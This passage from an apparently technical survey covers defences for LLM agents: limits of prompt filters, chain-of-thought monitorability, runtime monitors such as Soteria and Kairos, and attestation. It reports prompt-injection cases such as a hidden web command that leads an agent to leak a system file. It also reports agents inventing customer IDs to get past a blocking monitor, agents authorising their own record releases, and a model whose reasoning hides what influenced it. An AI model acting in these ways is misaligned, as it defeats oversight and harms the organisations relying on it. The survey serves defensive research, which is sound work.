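Better engineering can reduce these errors, but no filter can work for every possible model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved this under standard cryptographic assumptions in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They consider a filter that examines each prompt before an untrusted language model receives it. The filter's designer may query the model but cannot inspect its weights. The filter must also accept ordinary prompts, since otherwise it could succeed by rejecting everything.

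Their main theorem is that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of adversarial prompts that no filter significantly faster than the model can distinguish from the innocent ones. These adversarial prompts can make the model produce harmful output. The proof assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist, which are problems that are quick to create but take at least a set amount of computing time to solve. Three further theorems vary the conditions.

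| What the filter examines | Link between attacker and model | Assumption | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | None | Time-lock puzzles exist | Any that run significantly faster than the model |
| Prompts | They share a secret key | One-way functions exist | Any that run in polynomial time |
| Prompts | The attacker uses the model's public key | Public-key encryption exists | Any that run in polynomial time |
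| Outputs | None | Time-lock puzzles exist | Any efficient filter, even one slower than the model |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on such functions. Formally, a computation is usually considered feasible if it runs in polynomial time.

These results differ from Fatmi's lemma on intent, where the monitor lacks a necessary fact. In the main theorem here, the filter has the whole prompt but too little time to analyse it.

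The theorems prove that such models exist, but not that any model in use is one, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their models behave in a contrived way. Their conclusion that safety cannot come from filters outside a model is therefore stronger than their proofs support, because the proofs do not rule out filters that work on particular models. The main theorem also does not rule out a filter with as much computing power as the model. They reply that such a filter would itself need to be aligned, and that its owner might as well use it in place of the untrusted model.

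The result about outputs concerns harm that is hard to recognise. The paper says filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. P1 is therefore unaffected, but a filter to enforce P2 would have to determine what information a message reveals.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. A monitor that reads it may find evidence of corruption before the model calls a tool. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect such evidence. First, a long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through the written text, because a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models, processes each token through a fixed number of layers. Models that learned from human writing tend to keep that text readable. Second, models often write down their reasons even when they don't need to. For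 example, some have written that they were transferring money because a website told them to.

Researchers plant hints to test how completely a model's chain of thought records what influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user favours answer C. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When training rewarded the use of hints, models came to rely on them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports these results and applies the same design to 12 models with public weights.

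Young's rates are higher and vary widely. In 41,832 runs, hints changed the answer 10,276 times, and the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The measurement is imprecise, because three methods of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a monitor that reads only the answer would miss much of the evidence.

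These figures don't translate directly into a rate for detecting corrupted planners. A model can take a hint on a multiple-choice question with little reasoning, so the tests measure what it usually writes down more than what it needs to write down. Disclosure also depends on the kind of influence. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Still, if a corrupted planner revealed its corruption only 25% of the time, a chain of thought with no sign of corruption would lower the odds of corruption by only about a quarter.

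### Measuring what a monitor can infer

A monitor needs the chain of thought to reveal misbehaviour, which is a weaker demand than a complete account of the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, December 2025) measures this directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the design. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. There are three kinds of test:

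- In *intervention* tests, the researchers change something, such as adding a hint, and the monitor judges whether the change influenced the answer.
- In *process* tests, a problem has few valid solutions, and the monitor identifies the steps that the model took.
- In *outcome-property* tests, the researchers can check a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task, and the monitor tries to infer it.

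*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains that the score, called g-mean², is TPR × TNR in its simplest form. The TNR is the share of clean cases that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that flags everything or flags nothing scores zero.

Intervention tests need to correct for hinted answers that the model would have given anyway. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and in 60 of 100 with it. The hint accounts for about 40 of the 60 answers, but nobody can tell which 40. According to *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), the score therefore requires the monitor to flag at least the fraction attributable to the hint, here two-thirds, without labelling any single answer. An investigator who asks whether an injected sentence caused one particular email faces the same difficulty.

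A detector can score highly even when most of its alarms are false. The detector with 95% detection and 1% false alarms scores 0.94, though under 1% of its alarms were real. A detector that caught 94% of corrupted sessions and never raised a false alarm would get the same score.

Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought generally made models easier to monitor, and that monitors with access to the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had a language model rate whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether the reasoning contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored highly, but the method measures what models do by default, and Emmons and colleagues say that developers still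 need adversarial tests.

### GPT-6 Astra and the case for keeping the signal

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported a decline. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The system card repeats the earlier tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor:

| What the monitor sees | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
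|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Much of the decline comes from Astra's shorter chains of thought, some of which were empty or nearly empty. In two sets of tests, on destructive actions and health questions, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote as much as Sol, because a planted change shifted its answers while its written reasoning gave a plausible justification that didn't depend on the change. Part of the rise in the actions-only score is real, because Astra's final answers mentioned the planted change more often in some tests. In two other sets of tests, OpenAI attributes the rise to mistakes the monitor made about Sol.

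The necessity argument has weakened too. Astra can do far more than earlier models when it is prevented from reasoning in writing. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of tasks it can complete this way, measured by the time a person would need, may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI reports that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when researchers instructed it to.

OpenAI released Astra because other tests found it better behaved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. However, if the flags came from a monitor that reads the chain of thought, some of the drop could reflect evidence missing from that text rather than better behaviour.

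There is still a strong case for keeping written reasoning readable. Actions alone often cannot distinguish deliberate underperformance from an honest mistake, just as a record of tool calls could not distinguish the two planners that sent the same email for different reasons. Written reasoning is one of the few places where such planners might differ, but training a model to produce acceptable-looking reasoning could remove that evidence without changing the behaviour. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when choosing training methods and architectures. They also warn that reasoning with nothing suspicious in it is weak evidence of safety when the model could have done the task without writing anything down.

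One company's restraint may not be enough. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which run information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing anything. OpenAI is quite confident that this architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The experts Fortune cites were more worried that other companies would take the technique further, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

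### AgentSight: connecting text to system calls

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines a monitor in the operating system, which records the agent's actions, with one that reads the planner's text. Small programs in the Linux kernel record when a process starts, opens a file or connects to a network. Probes attached to the library that encrypts network traffic copy the agent's messages to its model before they are encrypted and the model's replies after they are decrypted.

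AgentSight then connects each model response to the events that followed. It checks whether the process descends from the agent's own, whether the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the response, and whether a file name, address or command in the response reappears in the system call. A second language model reads the combined trace and judges whether the actions fit the task.

In the one injection test, the researchers asked a coding agent to build a program. The project's instructions led it to a web page with a hidden command, and the agent sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and reduced them to 37. The second model gave the trace a high attack score because the actions did not fit the stated goal. AgentSight slowed three ordinary coding tasks by 0.4% to 4.9%.

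This shows that an agent's actions can be linked to its model's output, so a script that opens its own network connection no longer escapes notice. But one attack cannot establish a detection rate, and Zheng and colleagues report no false-alarm rate. AgentSight detected this leak but did not prevent it, because the file had already left by the time the trace was analysed. The second model also reads the attacker's text, which might mislead it as it misled the agent. The clues link an action to the output of the agent's model but do not show whether that output came from the user's request, an injection or a backdoor.

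### AgentGuard: learning how an agent behaves

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) looks for problems in the pattern of an agent's actions. It models the agent as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A developer defines the states and actions by hand. As the agent runs, AgentGuard counts how often each transition occurs and updates the probabilities. A program called a model checker then uses the updated model to calculate values such as the highest probability that the run will succeed or the expected number of steps remaining.

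Koohestani's example is an agent that repairs software. After forming a hypothesis about a bug, the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. If the expected number of remaining steps becomes very large, the agent is probably stuck in a loop, and AgentGuard can alert a person or stop the run. AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and Koohestani reports no attack detection rate for it. He lists prompt injection among the threats to agents but concentrates on their ordinary unpredictability.

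For the agent that summarises reports, a developer might define one state for "has not read D" and another for "has read D". Suppose the agent enters the second state in 1,000 ordinary sessions and never emails an outsider from it. The learned probability of an external email from that state is then zero. The model checker can search for the worst sequence of choices, but only among transitions in the model, so its search would not include a hostile planner sending that email. Koohestani acknowledges that runtime verification cannot prove anything about unobserved paths.

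### Why ordinary runs give the wrong probability

AgentGuard's counts can make a behaviour look rarer than it is. If none of 1,000 sessions includes an external email, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% of sessions, at 95% confidence. That bound applies only to future sessions that resemble the past ones.

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the agent emails an outsider after reading material *x*. Data from ordinary sessions can estimate the average of *p*(*x*) over the material the agent usually reads. An attacker chooses *x*, so the relevant figure is the largest *p*(*x*) among the documents the attacker could write. If one document in a million makes the agent leak every time and the rest never do, the average is one in a million and the maximum is 1. Running more ordinary sessions makes the estimate of the average more precise but gives almost no information about the maximum.

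A backdoor creates the same problem if its trigger never appears in ordinary work. Altered memory changes the agent after the estimate is made, so the estimate may no longer describe it. Testing with deliberate attacks gives more relevant figures, but only for the attacks that the testers tried.

### Probabilistic contracts

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that several monitors should each provide a stated probability of safety. Each monitor has a contract consisting of an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee that holds with some probability if the assumption is true. One monitor's guarantee supplies the next one's assumption.

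The paper's example is a care-home robot that must visit three residents. The first layer rejects a plan that would disturb someone during rest hours. The second checks the state of the world and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third monitors the robot's movement and halts it if someone steps into its path. The paper argues that a single check cannot cover all three cases, because the information needed for each becomes available at a different time.

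If the guarantees hold with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the chance that all three hold is at least

*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2,

whether or not their failures are independent. Three layers that each work 99% of the time give at least 97%. In a million sessions, that still allows 30,000 failures, far more than the 100 corrupted sessions in the earlier example. The exact figure is the product of three conditional probabilities: that the first guarantee holds, that the second holds given the first, and that the third holds given the other two.

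Another bound in the paper adds the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together. As stated, it is wrong when all three layers can fail at once. For example, if the layers only ever fail together, and do so 1% of the time, the system is safe 99% of the time, but the formula gives 100%. Subtracting the probability that all three fail together corrects the formula.

Failures that occur together help in some designs and hurt in others. These three layers guard against different dangers, and the system is safe only if all of them work, so more sessions are free of any failure when the layers fail in the same ones. When two detectors look for the same attack, one can catch what the other misses, but not if both fail together. An organisation that uses one language model for several monitors needs to know whether those monitors guard against different dangers or the same one.

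Bensalem and colleagues treat estimating the probabilities as an open problem. Each step of an agent's run depends on earlier steps, so standard statistical bounds for independent samples do not apply. A new version of the model requires new estimates, and conditions may drift while the old estimates are in use. The paper is mainly about safety and discusses attackers only briefly. A hostile document can make a contract's guarantee far less likely to hold than it was in testing, even though the contract's assumption remains true because an authorised employee really did make the request. The automaton for P1 avoids this problem because its guarantee does not depend on how often such documents turn up.

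## Benchmark experiments on checking plans and blocking actions

An agent that does nothing will never break P1, so a test of a monitor has to count finished tasks as well as broken rules. Benchmarks let researchers count both. In some experiments without an attacker, the agent breaks rules by mistake, such as by skipping a required check. In others, an attacker plants instructions in what the agent reads. Good results against mistakes are weak evidence that a monitor will stop attacks, because an attacker can adapt to the monitor.

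### A plan in Soteria

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, describe a system that checks an agent's plan before its first tool call, then checks each call as the agent makes it. In their main example, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The agent must first confirm that the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip, and the booking must be less than a day old. The first of these rules becomes a formula about the trace:

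∀*c*: Cancel. ∃*c′*: NoFlown. *c′* ≺ *c* ∧ *c′*.reservation = *c*.reservation ∧ *c′*.result = true.

In words, every call *c* that cancels a reservation must come after a call *c′* that checked the same reservation and returned "true". The same notation can express P1 as a rule that no call to read D comes before an external email. Other formulas restrict where a value can come from, for example by requiring the agent to calculate a refund from an earlier lookup. Each tool also has a *contract*, which states the conditions its inputs must meet and those its output will meet.

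A language model then writes the plan as a *guarded transition system*. This is a set of states joined by transitions, where each transition makes at most one tool call and may have a guard, a condition that must be true before the agent can take it. The model's first attempt might be this:

| State | Tool call | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | Fetch the reservation | Check age |
| Check age | Compute hours since booking | Check rules |
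| Check rules | None | Cancel, if 24 hours or less; otherwise Not permitted |
| Cancel | Cancel the reservation | Done |

The plan leaves out the check for flights already flown. Soteria translates the plan and the rules into Dafny, a program verifier, which tries to prove that every call respects its tool's contract, that the agent can't get stuck halfway, and that every path through the plan obeys every rule. The last proof uses a log of the calls along each path. On the path to "Done", the log contains a cancellation but no flown check, so the rule's formula is false and Dafny rejects the plan. Soteria then reports the broken rule to the model so that it can repair the plan. In the main experiments, the model had eight retries.

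Soteria can also check rules that require something to happen, because its plans are finite and contain no loops. It could prove that every successful path through a plan includes emailing the summary to the colleague, which is P3 applied to the plan. This doesn't contradict the theorem that no monitor can enforce P3, because another language model executes the plan and may never send the email.

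### When the agent leaves the plan

By default, the executing model sees the remaining steps of the plan but may call any tool. Before each call, a monitor adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls and evaluates the rules on the result. If the model tries to cancel a reservation without first checking whether the flight has been flown, the monitor blocks the call and names the missing step. The monitor can block such calls even if the model does not follow the plan at all, or if Dafny has not proved the plan correct. A stricter mode allows only the transitions in a fully proved plan, but it would also block a harmless lookup of the customer's other reservation.

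The guarantee is weaker for some rules. If a rule requires a later step, such as reading a file back after writing it, the monitor can only detect a missing step at the end of the task. If a rule depends on what a call returns, the monitor can't finish checking it until the call has run.

Both the proof and the monitor rely on correct tool contracts. The monitor compares each result with the contract and aborts the run if they disagree, but it checks only what the tool returns. If the cancellation tool also sent the customer's itinerary to an outside partner and the contract omitted this, neither the proof nor the monitor would detect it, and Zhang and Zhang's condition on effects would fail.

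### Results without an attacker

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks. Of these, 164 came from τ²-bench, in which a language model plays an airline or retail customer, and 43 came from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs with files, documents and terminals. They compared it with an unguarded agent and with three existing guards. NeMo Guardrails asks a language model to judge each call, while AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts check calls against written rules. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it and broke no rule. With Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models tested, the success rates were:

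| Guard | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 46.5% | 11.6% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 54.0% | 38.6% | 9.3% |
| AgentSpec | 56.0% | 37.7% | 9.3% |
| Agent Behavioral Contracts | 50.0% | 29.8% | 4.7% |
| Soteria | 88.0% | 90.4% | 18.6% |

Soteria's agents broke no rule in any task with any model, while no other setup kept more than 93% of tasks free of violations. The absence of violations follows largely from the design, because Soteria's monitor enforced the same formulas that were used to score the runs. The success rates are more informative. On retail tasks, unguarded Opus often gathered everything it needed and then passed the customer to a human, and it made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that called for one. A plan that named the change fixed this, so part of Soteria's advantage comes from better planning and has little to do with security.

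The researchers also added Soteria's parts one at a time, using GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks. With an unchecked plan, the agent had 44% success and 13 violations. Proving the plan raised success only to 46% and left 10 violations. Adding a library of ready-made sub-plans brought success to 50%, with 12 violations. Adding the per-call monitor raised success to 60% and removed the violations, which suggests that a proof about a plan does little for safety if the agent can depart from the plan.

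Some of Soteria's gains are uncertain. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria also reduced the number of tasks completed on Toolathlon, where Opus finished 18.6% with it and 30.2% without a guard, if violations are ignored. An airline task with Opus cost about $0.80 under Soteria and $0.32 without a guard, because Soteria writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. On Toolathlon, where one plan was enough, Soteria cost less than half as much as the unguarded agent.

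None of these runs included an attacker. An injected instruction to cancel a reservation that qualifies for cancellation would pass both of the airline's rules, since neither depends on whether the customer asked to cancel.

### Turning a policy into formulas

He and colleagues had a language model draft the formulas and then checked them by hand, which took a few hours per benchmark and produced 98 formulas in all. They corrected some and added others while auditing the results. This is good practice, but it means that the reported absence of violations was measured against rules that people had revised while working with the same benchmarks.

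One published formula is still too loose. The full airline policy also allows customers to cancel business-class tickets. In an unguarded run, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, which the paper describes as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. But the formula requires only that some earlier lookup showed business class. An agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again and confirmed that nobody had flown would satisfy both cancellation formulas.

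Translation by a language model alone can go wrong far more often. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review led from the University of Manchester, covers 38 studies of specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents. In Planetarium, one of the benchmarks it discusses, models translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal language for automated planners. GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations described the right problem. The best fine-tuned model got 34.2% right. A verifier would accept most of the wrong translations as input and could then produce a valid proof about the wrong problem.

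These figures are a poor guide to how often a current model would get P1 wrong, because GPT-4o is a 2024 model and translating a planning puzzle differs from writing a security rule. They do show that a syntax check can't replace a person who reads the formula to work out what it would permit.

The review rates this evidence Very Low on GRADE, a scale of confidence in evidence, which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. Seven of the review's nine principal claims received this rating, mainly because each rests on one or two studies in a narrow setting. None was rated High. Even these ratings may be too high, because Dantas and colleagues started every claim at High, whereas GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at Low. The review is also incomplete. When the team repeated its search in September 2026, it found only 13 of the original 38 studies,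 along with ten earlier studies that the first search had missed and all three reviewers judged eligible.

### Safe success and the cost of blocking

A monitor can block nearly every forbidden action while the agent still produces almost no usable work. The review therefore uses the *safe success rate*, the share of assigned tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a rule.

Suppose an agent receives 50 tasks and attempts 200 forbidden actions. The monitor blocks 188 of them, or 94%. The other 12 get through, each in a different task, so 12 tasks are unsafe. In 36 of the remaining 38 tasks, the monitor repeatedly blocks the agent, which never finishes. The agent completes only two tasks safely, so the safe success rate is 4%. Blocking the other 12 actions would raise the block rate to 100%, but the safe success rate might stay at 4% because the agent might not finish those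 tasks either.

According to Dantas and colleagues, the study *Verifier Tax* tested a monitor on agents doing τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor stopped an agent that hadn't authenticated a customer, the agent invented customer identifiers to get past the check. When the monitor blocked those attempts too, the agent invented more.

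The review also covers ProbGuard, which learns from past runs how likely an agent is to reach an unsafe state and intervenes early. In household tasks, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agent still completed 80.4% of the tasks. These two numbers don't show how many tasks were completed safely. The review mentions no attacker in either study and rates the evidence on both as Very Low.

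The *Verifier Tax* study used two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and other experiments suggest its figure is unusually bad. In the Soteria experiments, agents under the three existing guards completed between 15.8% and 56% of the airline and retail tasks without a violation, depending on the model and guard. On retail tasks, though, all three guards lowered Opus's rate of safe success, in one case from 46.5% to 29.8%.

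Task completion seems to depend heavily on what the agent receives after a refusal. Soteria shows the agent the remaining steps of a plan. Agent-C makes the model generate a permitted call in place of a forbidden one, and with it GPT-5's task completion rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. CaMeL instead loses tasks because it limits in advance what the agent can plan.

### Holding an effect until more is known

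Blocking also forces a monitor to decide early, when it may have little evidence. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent setting up a code repository. A web guide tells it to install a hook, a script that runs whenever someone commits code. Many legitimate guides do the same, so refusing every hook would disrupt ordinary work. But if the monitor allows this one and the guide is malicious, the attacker's script stays in the repository.

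Kairos holds the change back while the agent keeps working. The agent runs in a small virtual machine whose only routes to the outside are a file channel, a network channel and the user's terminal. When Kairos holds a file change, only the agent sees the changed file. When it holds a network request, the agent gets a stand-in reply. In the example, the agent commits its code, which runs the hook, and the hook tries to send the user's private key to an outsider. The policy blocks that request, and there is now good reason for the monitor to discard the hook.

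This is close to the edit automaton of Ligatti and colleagues, which could suppress an action and release it later. For everything except the agent's replies to its user, Kairos offers three guarantees:

- Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes through the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes observable outside.

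They apply whether the model is backdoored or deceived, and they cover the agent's scripts as well as its tool calls, because a script's requests have to leave through the same network channel. They require that there are no other channels and that the virtual machine, its host and the monitor work correctly. They also require that the company running the model doesn't collude with the attacker, since Kairos logs the agent's traffic to that company but never holds it. They don't cover covert channels.

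Kairos first blocks any effect that a rule forbids outright. Otherwise, it checks whether the values that steer the effect, such as a recipient or a command, came from a trusted source, and whether the destination is cleared for the data. If both checks pass, Kairos releases the effect. If not, a separate judge, which can be a person or a language model, decides whether to release it. The judge cannot override an outright ban.

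### If the judgement is wrong

Holding an effect allows more time for a decision but doesn't make that decision correct. If the judge releases an email that sends D to an attacker, the organisation loses D even though all three guarantees have held. The email passed through the monitor, became irreversible only on release, and was never refused.

The automatic checks can let a wrong action through without sending it to the judge. In the example of the employee who wanted a summary only for herself, a hidden line in the report told the agent to send it to a colleague. If the colleague's address appears only in the report, Kairos will hold the email, and the judge can compare it with the employee's request. But if the agent has also read the address in a trusted contact list, the address counts as trusted, and the email can go out without reaching the judge, provided the colleague is cleared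 for its contents.

Hempel and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which arises because Kairos tracks values by comparing their text. A model can also defeat the tracking by deliberately encoding a secret, so only the three guarantees still hold when the planner is hostile.

Mistaken refusals also do damage. Kairos can restore a file, but it can't remove anything from the model's context. The model may continue to treat the stand-in reply to an unsent request as real, so Kairos has to notify it of what was withheld.

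### Results with planted instructions

Kairos, unlike Soteria, was tested against an attacker. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as both agent and judge, Kairos reduced the attacker's success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. When no attack was present, the agent completed 85.1% of tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it. A strict version that refused everything the policy couldn't approve let through about as few attacks, but it completed only 42.7% of tasks. Holding effects and consulting a judge therefore let the agent complete about twice as many tasks with no measurable loss of security, though each configuration ran only once.

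Open-ended tasks were harder. On AgentDyn, a benchmark where the agent discovers what to do as it goes, Kairos cut the attack success rate from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the share of tasks the agent completed under attack also fell, from 55.5% to 37.1%. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their utility, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%, because a stand-in reply works poorly when the next step needs the real one.

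In another benchmark, AutoDojo, an attacker rewrites each injection over six rounds to get past the defence. The attacker succeeded 8.8% of the time against Kairos and 52.4% of the time against an undefended agent. The successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user had delegated authority to a document, such as a request to do whatever is on a to-do list. The judge treated the attacker's lines in the document as the user's wishes. This attacker learned only whether each attempt had worked, so one who knew the policy and could practise against the judge might do better.

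None of these benchmark runs used the virtual machine. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so Hempel and colleagues wrote an adapter that passed each simulated call to the monitor. The results therefore test the policy and the judge, while the argument from the design supports the three guarantees. In real use, the monitor would receive a file path or a web request instead of a named tool with labelled arguments, so it would probably have to send more decisions to the judge.

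### Rules that need several kinds of evidence

In Kairos's example, the evidence arrives late, but evidence can also be scattered across different kinds of data. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated agent that plans medical evacuations. An aircraft with a protective medical marking may cross the front line, but it may not carry military cargo. The agent requests the marking, plans a route, amends the cargo list and sends the aircraft across. The cargo field still reads "cargo", and the ammunition is listed only in the free text beside it. To refuse the crossing, a monitor needs to track the aircraft's position, keep a record that it holds the marking, and interpret the free text.

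Their design uses one monitor for location, one for the order and timing of events, and one for text. It first runs each tool call on a copy of the simulated world, and carries it out only if the monitors' combined verdict allows it. The text monitor can return "presumably violated" when its result is uncertain, and the operator chooses whether that verdict blocks the call or sends it to a person.

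In a suite of nine attacks, each monitor alone let seven succeed, and the best pair let three succeed. All three together stopped eight, and also stopped the ninth when they were set to block presumed violations. They refused none of nine legitimate runs. However, the researchers designed the attacks around their own rules, and the text monitor only matches words on a fixed list, so an attacker who called the ammunition something else could get past it. The monitors also made no errors on 400 randomly generated variations in each of two settings, but these came from the same families of attack.

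The random variations did expose a bug that the hand-written cases had missed. The software stored a permission under a partner organisation's name but, in one situation, looked it up under a security domain's name. It therefore refused all 33 legitimate requests of that kind until the researchers fixed the bug.

Kekatos and colleagues also tested whether the monitors prevent violations caused by ignorance rather than attack. In 400 simulated missions without an attacker, a scripted planner that didn't know the rules on sharing medical records broke them 77% of the time. With the monitors in place, it never broke them, but its delivery rate fell from 100% to 85%. In every failed mission, no permitted facility was within reach, so failing was the correct outcome.

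The attack was an instruction planted for a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B. The model reached the forbidden state in six of 12 unguarded runs and in none of 12 guarded ones. With so few runs, the true rate under guard could still be as high as 24%. Even without a planted instruction, the monitors refused an average of 4.6 calls per run, which the model then had to work around.

### Routes around a correct rule

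The most useful experiments in the paper attack the monitors instead of the planner. One rule keeps casualty records out of systems that aren't cleared for them. The location monitor correctly stopped the agent from opening a data feed that would have exposed a record. But three other tools, which created, copied and summarized records, could put a record somewhere without triggering the check. An agent could copy the record to the forbidden system, or open the feed while there was no record to protect and create the record afterwards.

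Kekatos and colleagues found these gaps through an audit, a test that changed the order of steps, and a live run in which an agent came across one on its own. They have since added a test that uses every tool able to place a record to try placing one somewhere forbidden, and fails unless the monitor refuses. All five such tools now pass.

Another rule required someone to authorise the release of a record. The agent had access to the tool that granted authorisation, so it authorised the release itself and released the record. The timing monitor found an authorisation in the log and counted the obligation as met. The same method worked on a rule about deleting records. According to the paper, the location monitor still refused the prohibited effect in these cases, so forging an authorisation was presumably enough only when the destination was permitted. The fix was to log who issued each authorisation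 and ignore any that came from the agent.

Neither failure involved a badly written rule. A rule about an effect is only as reliable as the list of ways to produce that effect, and proving the rule doesn't produce that list. This is Anderson's condition that the system always invoke the monitor, applied to each effect. P1 has the same weakness if its definition of external email misses a channel, so an organisation should test every tool, script and order of steps that might let text out, as well as anything that lifts a restriction. For example, if a manager's approval can unlock external email, the agent must not be able to record that approval.

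Soteria's formulas name particular tools, so the cancellation rules would not cover a new tool that also cancels reservations until someone added it to them. Kairos monitors the channels out of the machine and would catch the new tool's request however the agent made it, but it would have less information about the request's purpose. Hempel and colleagues regard the two kinds of enforcement as complementary.

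## Trusted execution environments: what attestation proves and what prototypes show

The guarantees of Kairos hold only if its virtual machine, host and monitor all work correctly. An organisation that rents its servers can't easily check this, because whoever administers the host can normally read a virtual machine's memory and change its software. With a trusted execution environment, the organisation no longer has to trust the host's administrator. This environment is often a *confidential virtual machine*, which runs a whole operating system in memory that the host cannot read. Attestation lets the organisation check what that machine loaded.

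### An attestation from start to finish

Suppose the organisation wants to run its report-summarising agent on a rented server. It has approved one kernel, one set of model weights and one policy engine that enforces P1. It encrypts the weights, and releases the decryption key and the agent's email password only to a machine that has loaded exactly these three items.

1. *The platform measures the software.* Before the virtual machine starts, trusted firmware computes a hash of its initial contents. On Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, these include the kernel image and its start-up options, as Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Airlock*. The firmware can add later items to a running value. If that value is *R* and the new item has the hash *m*, the firmware replaces *R* with *H*(*R* ‖ *m*), where *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. No software can take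 an item out again afterwards.
2. *The verifier sends a challenge.* This is a random number that the verifier has never used before.
3. *The platform signs a token.* The token contains the measurements and the challenge. The certificate for the signing key leads back to the maker of the chip.
4. *The verifier compares.* It checks the signature, confirms that the challenge is its own, and compares the measurements with the values it expects.
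5. *A key broker releases the secrets.* It encrypts them so that only the attested machine can read them.

If the host's administrator loads a policy engine without P1, the measurement will not match, so the broker will withhold the key and the agent will be unable to load its model. Without the challenge, the administrator could run the approved software once, save the token, swap the software and present the old token. Without the last step, a failed attestation would only produce a warning, and the agent could keep running.

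A measurement covers only what the designer chose to measure. A hash of the kernel does not cover a policy file that the kernel downloads later, unless the firmware adds that file to the running value. A matching hash also identifies a program without showing what it does. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, a company that builds on this hardware, gives an example from Google's cloud. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, along with signed measurements, but not the source code. A customer can confirm that a machine runs the firmware Google intended, but has to reverse-engineer that firmware to find out what it does.

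### Extending the check to GPUs

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so protecting only the main processor would leave the weights and the agent's context exposed on the GPU. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design that joins the main processor's trusted execution environment to one on a Hopper or Blackwell GPU. When the workload needs a secret, such as the model's decryption key, a program inside the virtual machine requests it from an outside key broker. The broker releases the key only after checking evidence about the environment, and the machine then decrypts the model inside protected memory.

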